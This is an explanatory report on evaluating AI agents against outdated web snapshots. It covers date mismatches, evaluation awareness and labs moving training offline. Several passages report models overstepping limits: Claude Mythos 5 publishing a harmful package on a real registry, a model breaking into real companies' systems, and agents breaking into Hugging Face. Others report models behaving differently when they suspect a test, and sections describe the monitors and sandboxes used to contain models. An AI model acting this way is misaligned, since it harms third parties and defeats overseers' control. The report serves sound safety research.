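Suppose a government asks an agent in December 2026 whether it needs to prepare for AI that can do remote work, and the agent can read only a snapshot of the internet from 5 December 2025. The agent will find the 2.5% figure in a good source published only about five weeks before the snapshot. It can reasonably conclude that AI fails at nearly all such work, that large job losses are some way off, and that the government should collect data and look again in a year, but that year has already passed.

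An agent that knows the real date could try to allow for the delay by extending the trend, but the trend in its pages is out of date too. METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the organization's 2026 update. As a starting point, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview from 3 January, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. (The interview is a month too late for the snapshot, but the figure is a fair baseline for the end of 2025.)

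| Assumed doubling time | Time horizon after one year | Reaches 24 hours after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 16 hours | 16 months, in spring 2027 |
| 3.6 months | about 49 hours | 8 months, in summer 2026 |

If a safety rule took effect once models could handle 24-hour tasks, the agent would advise that there were still a few months to prepare. But METR's November report already puts the best public models past that threshold, at up to 27 hours. That figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the 49 hours in the table.

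The old pages would also mislead the agent about whether AI is speeding up its own development, which many people consider central to the risk. METR studied this inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in the development work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment more than they should need to.

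Even well-informed people had expected a smaller speedup. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An agent that accurately summarized the expert forecasts in its snapshot could easily have given too low an estimate.

How much AI has advanced is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons are measured on tidy tasks with checkable answers and greatly overstate what models can do in messy real work. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a time horizon of a few hours, far below 27. But that success rate was 23% in March, so it doubled in seven months. The best score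 on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real paid projects, rose more than sixteenfold. Even a sceptic about AI's abilities in December 2026 would find the December 2025 pages badly out of date.

Some of what the agent wrote would still be right. The argument "If AI agents can do most remote work, tax revenue from wages will fall" is as good as it was a year ago, but a claim about whether agents can do that work goes out of date. Policy advice usually mixes the two, and a reader can't easily tell which sentences depend on a year-old number.

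Outdated sources can mislead anyone using a snapshot to study how an AI system thinks about AI risk. An agent that calls the danger distant may seem complacent, or even seem to be playing down its own abilities, when it has only summarized its sources accurately. A grader with an equally old answer key would instead mark the outdated claims as correct.

### Where a year hardly matters

For many subjects, a year-old web is as good as today's. Shrinivasan and Razniewski give Albert Einstein's children and Tesla's founders as examples of facts that can no longer change. A person's birthplace is fixed, and most facts about a person stop changing when the person dies. If each fact in a history of the French Revolution has a 0.1% chance of changing in a year, because historians occasionally find new documents, a conclusion that depends on 50 of them still has a 95% chance of holding after a year.

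Treating every old page with the same suspicion would therefore be a mistake. Karhade tested this on an artificial database in which some facts were permanent and others lasted days. Ignoring age gave a score of 0.274 on a standard measure of search quality. Discounting every fact for age at the same rate lowered the score to 0.015, because the permanent facts sank to the bottom of the results. Using different rates for different kinds of fact brought it back to 0.260, still no better than ignoring age.

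The answer to a question about the past can depend on the present. The answer to "Who won the 2010 World Cup?" will always be Spain. "How many World Cups has Spain won?" sounds just as historical, but the answer changed from one to two in July 2026, and every page in a December 2025 snapshot supports "one".

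## When the dates do not fit: models that infer they are being tested, from 2025

An agent limited to year-old pages may notice how old they are. In the worked case, with a snapshot from December 2025, Claude Fable 5.2 may find that no search returns a page from the past year, or that the computer's clock is a year ahead of the news. It may also search for something it remembers, such as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, and find nothing. Setting the clock back makes the date match the pages, but the model still remembers later events.

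Such signs can be strong evidence that a model is being tested. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to being in a test, and that a real search tool returns nothing from the past year in one session out of a thousand, perhaps because its index has broken. In a snapshot test, this happens every time. When the model finds no recent results, Bayes' rule raises the odds of a test from 1:99 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%. Because this inference is sound, more capable models should make it more often.

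### GPT-5 and the true date

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, ran into this problem in 2025 without using a snapshot. In its post *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore*, the company complained that OpenAI was giving GPT-5 the real date whenever a developer's software called the model. Andon Labs had set its simulated business on 10 August 2026. GPT-5 mini detected a conflict with its "system date of September 17, 2025" and considered asking whether to simulate the later date.

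The model then remarked that the simulation seemed simplified, and it described a daily $2 fee as something the simulation would deduct. Andon Labs argued that models can now recognize a scenario set on any other date as a simulation, and that they may behave differently once they do. The quoted reasoning supports the first claim well. For the second, the post cites other research on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, but it doesn't show that GPT-5's results changed.

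Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, had already confirmed that the hidden prompt included the date. When he told GPT-5 to speak French and asked for the date, it gave the correct one in French. OpenAI had a reasonable motive for adding such information. In an earlier thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply on the company's behalf explains that GPT-4o mini made more mistakes about the past year without a sentence stating its knowledge cutoff. Most developers want the model to have the current date, and only the few who run tests want to set it themselves.

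In the comments on Andon Labs' post, someone speaking for OpenAI offered to look at letting developers override the date, but later wrote that it wouldn't happen soon. Another commenter asked why Andon Labs didn't just insert today's date before each run. Andon Labs answered that it then couldn't repeat the same test on later models. The commenter replied that later models would recognize any fixed date as past, and Andon Labs explained that it picks a future date. That works for an invented business, but not for an evaluator using a snapshot of the internet, which can't include pages from the future.

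The broadest reply was that models can detect a test from more than the date. A model in real use will normally have the full internet, so a model that finds an oddly limited or inconsistent version can infer that it is still being tested. This seems right about inconsistency but less convincing about limits, since many real agents work inside company networks with little or no web access.

Later models handle the conflict better. In February 2026 a developer told four models to behave as though the date were 6 February, and described the results in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models gave that date. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, on the grounds that OpenAI's hidden message outranked the developer's. A reply in the thread reproduces a hidden message for GPT-5.2 that lets developers override its defaults, which may explain the difference.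 Users report in *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* that OpenAI still gave GPT-5.4 a date, along with a training cutoff more than a year too early.

A model can also give the requested date without believing it, because the wording "Behave as though today's date is" makes clear that today is some other date.

### What a model does when it suspects a test

Models before GPT-5 had also remarked on being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 case in which Claude 3 Opus did so unprompted during an information-retrieval task. Safety evaluators need to know whether the suspicion changes how a model behaves, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking will pass the test and may then misbehave in use.

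*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task built to tempt it. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut this to 7%. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative and come from one environment, but the design is good because nothing else in the task changed.

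*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses the same method on four models in six languages. Compared with a note describing ordinary use, a note announcing a formal safety evaluation shifted the models' behavior on harmful requests by 13.8 on the study's scale. A note saying the company logs responses to improve its service shifted it by only 2.5. So the models reacted much more to the idea of a test than to the idea that someone might read their answers.

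Suspicion can also make behavior worse. AI Engineer (2026) summarizes a talk by Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs about a case in which Fable considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and so couldn't be harmed. A model that thinks someone is grading its conduct has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks its surroundings are fake may decide that nobody gets hurt. Dates that don't fit point most directly to fake surroundings, so they could make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

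Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured both suspicions in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often the models tried to attack outsiders who had no part in the exercise.

| Model | Attempted the attack | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
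|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model nearly always stated, correctly, that the results were fake. The low figures for the newest Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models suspected a test of their *conduct* far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from the models getting better at guessing when they are being tested.

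Anthropic's own figures leave a similar gap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that treating the situation as a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The company didn't estimate how those choices changed, or by how much, and readers need to know the direction of the change to interpret the 43% figure.

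A correlation between suspecting a test and behaving well can also come from how researchers define good behavior. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* originally showed GPT-5 acting covertly less often in tasks where it more often suspected a test. A stricter definition of deception then cut the rate of covert action in one coding task from 57% to 2.1%. GPT-5 had rarely suspected a test in that task, so the correlation weakened.

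Counting what models write about being tested probably misses much of what they detect. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of each of six open-weight models to calculate a score meant to separate test prompts from real users' messages. When one of each was compared, the score at the best layer ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no hint of awareness, and the internal score barely predicted which outputs would give one.

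The score doesn't prove hidden suspicion, since the test prompts came from standard benchmarks and the others from ordinary chats, and it may partly reflect differences in style. But it does mean that when a model's reasoning doesn't mention odd dates, this is weak evidence that the model didn't notice them. Anthropic concedes more generally in its 2026 risk report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

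### Real situations taken for staged ones

The opposite error is to mistake real life for a test. An agent handling a company's payments on 5 January 2026 might read that the United States has captured the president of Venezuela. If it decides that both the news and the company are fictional, it may approve a transfer that it would otherwise have checked. Gemini 3 similarly mistook the real year, 2025, for a trick, but it had no important task at the time, so the mistake only led to an argument.

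Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, partly because of the date. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which the model was told that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected. The model published a harmful software package on a real public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry took it down. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong. It then dismissed this concern, partly because it didn't recognize the genuine security certificates and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged.

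As with Gemini 3, the date was not evidence that the scenario was staged. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, so every real computer the model used after release would show 2026 or later. A search tool that returns nothing from the past year is some evidence of staging, because that seldom happens in real use.

A second Anthropic model, used for internal research, wondered whether it was in a sealed, "future-dated" replica of the world. It had noticed odd signs, including replies that seemed to come back too fast. After testing these signs at length, it wrongly concluded that it was in a replica. It then broke into real companies' systems, and stopped when it recognized a company's name. When researchers replayed its deliberation, it decided in 75% of the replays that the internet was simulated.

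Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to false beliefs, but by September 2026 it had come to doubt this. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received, one at a time and without the rest of the task. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognized a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. The model was able to interpret the evidence correctly, but while pursuing its goal it nearly always chose the interpretation that let it continue.

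The researchers also edited the record to make the internet look more real, just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of runs in which the model stated that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only a direct statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route. This suggests that the year 2026 was more an excuse for publishing than the cause of it.

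Mythos 5's answers after a separate incident at the UK institute support the same conclusion. It had targeted a real software developer, and when Järviniemi and colleagues later asked it whether the developer was real, it cited the year 2026 as a reason to doubt it in 12% of its answers. In about 1%, it cited the agreement between independent websites on the date, which is what anyone would expect from the real world. If the model treats dates as signs of staging both when they look wrong and when they agree, it isn't really weighing them as evidence.

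Models also suspect staging in everyday work, though not often. OpenAI has reported a rate of 0.76% in its internal use, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. Real sessions vastly outnumber tests, so even a low rate matters. Suppose one session in a hundred is a test, and a model suspects a simulation in 24% of tests (GPT-5.6 Sol's figure above) and 0.76% of real sessions. Then about three quarters of the sessions in which it suspects a simulation are real. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different models and measures, but it supports the line cheema quotes from Anthropic's constitution for Claude that it is prudent to act as if the consequences may be real.

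### Are dates a minor cue?

There is a good case that dates hardly matter compared with the other clues that give a test away. In the UK incident, 90% of Mythos 5's answers cited a file that the developer kept for an AI coding assistant, while 12% cited the year. The writing style of the prompts may be enough on its own to make models infer a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) told models in their standing instructions that they were talking to real users, but the way the prompts were written still led them to indicate that they were being tested.

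A model can also infer from the task itself that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by its surroundings. The researchers took records of their own real coding sessions and rebuilt the tasks inside the test environment. If a model is more suspicious of a rebuilt everyday task than of the original session, the surroundings are causing the difference. Correct dates can reduce only this kind of suspicion, because a request that practically invites blackmail will look like a test whatever the date.

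One project came close to testing dates directly. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated habitat, and the agents worked out that it was a simulation. Their reports mentioned timestamps that counted up from zero and a clock that stood still, as well as equipment readings of zero and placeholder names for the crew. After the researchers corrected all of these, the agents stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports. Because the corrections were made together, the result doesn't show how much the dates contributed.

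None of these studies isolates dates as the cue. The February 2026 test gave all four models the same conflicting date, had no version with consistent dates for comparison, and didn't measure whether the models suspected a test. How much dates matter probably depends on the kind of test. A wrong date is one of many flaws in a test built around an invented company, but a good snapshot consists of real pages by real people, so its age may be the only thing wrong with it.

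A fairly simple experiment would settle it. An agent would run through three versions of one scenario with something at stake, such as a customer's refund. In the first, the emails, web pages, clock and stated date all agree. In the second, only the clock and stated date change, to a year later. In the third, the dates agree but the customers have placeholder names, so the effect of dates can be compared with that of another known cue. The model's training data has to end before the scenario's date, or what it learned in training will contradict even the consistent version.

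The main result should be what the agent does about the refund, with anything it writes about tests recorded separately. That record should distinguish noticing an odd clock from suspecting an evaluation. *Trilemma* (2026) has a usable scheme for this. It classifies an agent as aware of a simulation if it only notices that time advances with each action, and as suspecting a test if it attributes a fake timestamp to whoever built the scenario.

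About 30 runs of each version would be enough to reliably detect an effect as large as the one from peralice's added line, 34% against 7%. Telling 15% from 10% would take nearly 700 runs of each. The opposite error needs a separate comparison. One version would include real news from after the model's training, the other would include real but older news, and researchers would count how often the agent skips a check that it would normally make.

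## Leading laboratories take testing and training offline, 2026

Before 2026, evaluators stored web pages mainly to repeat a test or to hide an event's outcome from the model. Safety has since become the main reason at the largest AI companies. In 2026, models under test acted on real outside systems without permission, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and many later reports describe. In October, Anthropic ended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that its most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web.

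A forecasting test needs pages from before the outcome. A company that stores a copy of the web to protect real websites only has to keep the model away from those sites, so it can use pages saved the same day. If the copy is out of date, that is a side effect and easy to overlook.

### Anthropic's decision of 9 October

Anthropic first tried to monitor its models more closely. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious as they happen. If a model aggressively probed its test environment or unexpectedly had internet access, the classifier blocked the action, ended the task and alerted a person.

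In October, Anthropic extended an existing cutoff of live internet access to all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company was responding to new cases of unintended model actions, which it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and considered much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. The new cases weren't confined to cybersecurity tests, so restricting those tests alone would not have prevented them. The decision doesn't stop customers from using Claude on the live web, or outside evaluators from testing a released model there.

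The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic will keep the restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company tested its new detection and blocking tools on the cases it had disclosed, and they blocked every one. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the tools also have to catch behavior that nobody has seen yet. Even a perfect record on new cases would have to be long to establish reliability. Tools that missed 14% of dangerous actions would have about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The condition as reported has no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to meeting it.

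Anthropic also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. People use these tests to compare models from different companies, and moving a test offline can change the scores, as it did for the models that Zhu and colleagues ran on both live and stored pages. Anyone comparing a new Claude model with an older one, or with a competitor's, now has to check which version of the test each model took.

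### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI made the change in stages. After its test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused all research-cluster work in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then examined the remaining kinds of work one by one. By September it was training frontier models without the live web. On 20 September a model got out anyway, and OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October.

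OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, therefore described a system that was already running, which the company calls an "offline world". A company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) describes a cached version of the web in which models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) reports that OpenAI saved real pages and built an index so that models could search them, and that all reinforcement learning for its frontier models now uses this stored web.

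Models can't practice using applications on saved pages alone, because they can't add an appointment to a saved calendar page, for example. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, which relays a TechCrunch article, mentions simulated versions of the internet alongside the cached copies. As 虎嗅网 notes, *WebArena* and other projects had already built similar environments. Now, however, a leading company relies on one to train its best models.

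OpenAI says the live web isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", Engadget reports. Engadget doesn't list the exceptions, but testing whether a model can find this morning's news would be an obvious candidate. The company intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't described those safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) repeated the policy on 18 November.

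OpenAI's offline environment still has links to outside systems for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company can't yet isolate its tests completely, because it needs some outside links to run them and to let people supervise the models.

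OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the system, using hundreds of billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The models found weaknesses in almost every remaining service. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and concluded that the models had no easy way to escape without its monitors noticing. It still expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

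A stored copy of the web protects well against a model that oversteps during an ordinary task. If the model submits a form it should have left alone, the form never reaches a real website. The stored pages don't stop a model that is trying to escape, so safety then depends on the barriers and the monitoring. A gap in the barriers can also spoil the test, because an agent that reaches the live web can read today's news.

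### How old are the pages?

Neither Engadget nor Constantin gives the age of OpenAI's cached pages or how often the company replaces them, and the Tribune gives no dates for the pages in Anthropic's offline tests. Without this information, people outside the companies can't judge how out of date the tests are.

Suppose a company reports that its model gave the current answer to 58% of questions about facts that change about once every two years. The model relies only on its search results, and every page was accurate when the company saved it. If the pages were a month old, 96% of these facts would still be true by the constant-rate formula, so the model would have missed well over a third of the answers it could have found. If the pages were a year old, only 61% would still be true, so the model would have found nearly all the available answers. Readers therefore need to know the age of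 the pages to judge from the score how well the model searches.

An outsider also couldn't tell whether the model's training data was newer than the web pages it used as evidence. GPT-6 Astra's training data, for example, would be slightly newer than pages from March 2026 but older than pages from September.

The refresh schedule matters as much as the date. If a company tests one model in October and its successor the following April, replacing the pages in between gives the two models different tests, while keeping them leaves the second model with evidence that is six months more out of date. A company may also replace busy news sites every day and quiet sites once a year, so the pages have no single date. An agent could then read a fresh report of Spain's second World Cup win alongside an older team profile that lists only one, and wrongly conclude that one of the sources was unreliable.

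A separate program can download new pages and pass them into the closed environment, which keeps the pages fresh without giving the model internet access. After each update, somebody has to check that the tasks still work and that the answer key is still right, and scores from before and after are harder to compare. Publishing the date of the pages would be much easier. It might help later models recognize the offline web, but a model can often estimate the date from the pages anyway.

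Outdated pages could also affect what a model learns in training. Suppose a training question asks for Apple's newest iPhone, and the stored pages are from August 2026, before Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro. If the answer key is equally old, the model gets a reward for naming the iPhone 17 series, and over many such questions it may learn to treat whatever it finds as current. If somebody has updated the key but not the pages, a model that accurately reports what it found gets no reward, and may learn to distrust search. The size of either effect would depend on how many training questions are about things that change. Old pages would hardly affect coding tasks or questions about history.

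### Can a model learn to behave well offline?

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that work on the live web. One objection to offline training is that a model may need practice on real websites to be useful and learn to behave well there. According to UNN, TechCrunch noted that it is still unknown how well OpenAI's approach will work compared with letting models use the open internet.

The existing evidence favors the companies' view that offline training is useful. Apple's small model got better at using live websites after training on recorded or synthetic ones. A frontier model has to learn more than basic browsing skills, such as operating a date picker, but those skills do seem to carry over to live websites.

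Good behavior is harder to practice offline, because mistaken orders and offensive messages in a stored web don't reach anyone. If a model works out that its actions there have no consequences, it may learn only how to behave in a replica, and act differently when real people are involved. A model that has seen only replicas in training also has some reason to assume that the real internet is a replica too. Claude Mythos 5 showed the danger of this when it dismissed signs that it was on the real internet and continued with an attack.

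OpenAI gives models more access as they develop. *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their training in safety and alignment (pursuing the aims their developers intend). OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when alignment is least certain. Employees then use the model for practical work before customers get access to it, and OpenAI monitors every internal use that involves tools. With each step, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the product.

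The Tribune reports that Anthropic is extending its alignment training, which had focused on coding, to web search and computer use. The company is also removing or repairing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions on their tools. This addresses the worry more directly, since a model can learn offline to stop when it meets a restriction. Anthropic acknowledges that alignment training may not be enough to prevent unintended actions, so it also wants restricted access and monitoring.

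The companies seem right to start offline, mainly because the owners of real websites never agreed to take part in training an unfinished model. But the companies now get their best evidence of how a model behaves on the live web only after employees or customers have started using it, when a serious problem may be expensive to fix. Tests on live sites, with the owners' consent, could provide some of that evidence earlier.

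### The cost of isolation

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating AI data centers from the internet would practically require a company to move its research teams into the buildings, in Iowa or elsewhere. Adler doubted that the security benefits would justify the burden, especially for a company acting alone.

An anonymous OpenAI security engineer had made a related point on X, replying to people who wondered why OpenAI didn't simply unplug its models. The engineer said that training runs need many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers are constantly creating, changing and testing environments.

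Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* describes a compromise in which the models have access only to the offline environment, while researchers still run their experiments remotely and do not have to move to Iowa. OpenAI avoided most of the difficulties Adler associated with complete separation by keeping some connections, which it must continue to defend.

OpenAI now requires a simulated attack before each frontier training run and has reserved substantial computing power for continuous testing. It has acknowledged that its stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the 11-day pause in September is the only part of this with a clear size. Anthropic had taken its own evaluations offline two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, though that decision was about testing and OpenAI's was mainly about training.

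### Offline search for ChatGPT customers

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a similar option for certain business, education, healthcare and government customers. With this setting on, ChatGPT searches pages that OpenAI has already indexed and cached instead of running a live search for each request. This helps keep a customer's search queries from going to an outside search provider, whereas the stored web used in training mainly protects websites from the model.

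On its help page, OpenAI recommends the setting for stable subjects and advises customers to use live search for the latest information if their organization allows it. OpenAI doesn't guarantee when it will refresh any page, and its schedule varies with the site's popularity, its technical setup and whether it allows OpenAI to copy it. New and rarely visited pages are among those most likely to be missing. The help page covers only ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how fresh OpenAI's training pages are.

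Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks ChatGPT whether a regulator has issued a new warning about a drug. The cache may contain the regulator's page from before the warning, and ChatGPT could cite it accurately while giving a dangerous answer. The search results may not show when OpenAI saved the page. OpenAI therefore advises against the setting for anyone who needs proof that a source was current. The pharmacist should instead upload the regulator's latest notice or check its website directly.

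Stored pages can still contain malicious instructions that someone planted before OpenAI saved them. ChatGPT also may not show that offline search is on, so if an administrator chooses the setting, an employee who doesn't know about it could mistake a months-old page for a current one.

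## How evaluators correct for the mismatch

The simplest correction for an old copy of the web is to tell the model how old the copy is. In the worked case, evaluators could add one line: "Your search tool covers the web up to 5 December 2025, and today is 5 December 2026." An agent given this line has no reason to treat an empty search as proof that the United States never captured Maduro, and it can attach a date to whatever it reports. The line is easy to add, but it doesn't supply the missing pages, it makes the setup look artificial, and models often fail to apply a date they are given.

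### Does stating the date change the answers?

The best test so far comes from Vietnam, which went from 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025, changing the correct province for thousands of addresses. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models about old addresses, without search. At least 20 of the models had learned about the reform. Fourteen of those 20 had learned both maps but usually answered plain questions from the old one, giving only the new province in at most 11% of their answers.

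The researchers then put a post-reform date in various places, including the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They also compared models with and without reasoning, a stage in which the model works things out before answering.

| Where the date appeared | Reasoning | Answers naming only the old province |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is" in the system prompt | Off | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models |
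| From a date tool or an earlier message | Off | 69–99% |
| "As of" in the question | Off | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for the other |
| "As of" in the question | On | None for seven of eight models |

As-of questions therefore seem to work much better than a date in the background. Phan and Nguyen planned this comparison after seeing their main results and ran most versions once, on 80 addresses. In a repeat with 300 addresses and six models, without reasoning, the as-of wording again did better.

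An evaluator using an old snapshot often needs the model to set aside newer knowledge. When told that today was 1 January 2025, every model named only the old province in 80–100% of its answers. Most also did so without being given a date, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so only 6% of the time. Adding "as of January 2025" to the question had a similar effect on nine of the 11 models, but GPT-6-Luna and Tencent's HY4 named only the old province in less than half of their answers.

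A date in the question can also make a model overcorrect. Given a post-reform date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 moved some addresses to a neighboring province even though their province hadn't changed. An as-of question also no longer tests whether the agent would have considered the date without being prompted.

*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) tested a search agent using one model, Qwen3-235B, and varied only the system prompt. Accuracy rose from 16.0% to 24.6% when the prompt stressed that the questions were about the present. It reached 28.2% when the model also had to resolve relative times such as "yesterday", and 30.6% when the prompt distinguished old dates in the search results from the current date. Even with the best prompt, the agent got more than two thirds of the questions wrong.

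### Instructions to allow for elapsed time

Companies that run chatbots need similar instructions. In the November 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff and fills in the current date for each conversation. Claude should answer "the way a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" when talking to someone from the current date. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should give the latest name it knows, add that this may be outdated, and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny later events that it can't check, a rule that would have kept a chatbot from flatly denying Maduro's capture.

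Anthropic has also corrected individual facts. Willison notes that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise answer that he was not. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2026. A general instruction covers changes that nobody thought to list, but it works only if the model applies it.

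Built-in dates can help. The software for Meta's open model Muse-Glimmer normally gives it a training cutoff and today's date. The model named only the new Vietnamese province in 55% of its answers with these dates and in 9% without them.

Evaluators usually have to write such instructions themselves. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the company's published prompts don't apply to its API, which other people's software uses to call a model. Copying a published prompt into a snapshot test can backfire, because if the evaluator fills in 5 December 2025 as the date, Opus 5 has to answer as a person from May 2026 talking to someone from the previous December. The published prompt is also for chats with web search turned off, so it doesn't cover a search tool whose pages are older than the model's memory. An instruction for that case would need to give the snapshot date and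 tell the model to label each statement as coming from the pages or from memory.

Some researchers try the opposite and instruct the model to forget. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) uses prompts which state that the model's memory "ends on December 31" of a chosen year and that it must assume it never learned anything later. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* starts from one of these prompts and tries to improve it. But *ExAnte* found that models often use later knowledge despite an explicit cutoff, so these instructions are a weak safeguard for forecasting.

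### One date everywhere

If the evaluator wants the snapshot to pass for the present, the clock, files, emails and pages must all agree on the date. Epochal sells sandboxes built this way. The work is tedious because dates appear in so many places, including file timestamps, software versions and security certificates. A company that hosts a model may also add the date. When Phan and Nguyen used GPT-5.5 through a reseller, it gave the real date in all seven checks, although their prompts didn't contain it. Asking the model for the date in a separate session is an easy way to catch this.

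A model may also fail to check a correct clock. Five of six models without reasoning never used a date tool that the researchers offered but didn't tell them to use. Consistent files also don't change what the model remembers.

The date evaluators give a model can affect its score even when the questions have nothing to do with time. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date given to six open models. A median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong when the date changed from one to another within 2024 to 2026. Most of the switches canceled out, so the overall score typically moved by about two points.

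Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models with every date in 2024. Scores on the best and worst dates differed by up to six points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on math. Comparing the extremes of a whole year makes the effect look larger than an evaluator would normally see, but the effect could still change the order of models with similar scores. No date was consistently better, so which date evaluators choose matters less than giving every model the same one.

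Safety results can also depend on the date. Zahran and colleagues took 786 *jailbreaks*, prompts that had got a small Llama model to break its rules, and reran them on eight other dates chosen at random. Between 15% and 32% of the jailbreaks failed.

### Marking against the right answers

Suppose a test has 200 questions, and the answers to 40 of them have changed since the snapshot. An agent's answers match the snapshot on 90% of the changed questions and 90% of the unchanged ones, and none of its other answers is correct today.

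| Questions | Number | Right by the snapshot's key | Right by today's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unchanged | 160 | 144 | 144 |
| Answer changed | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 180 (90%) | 144 (72%) |

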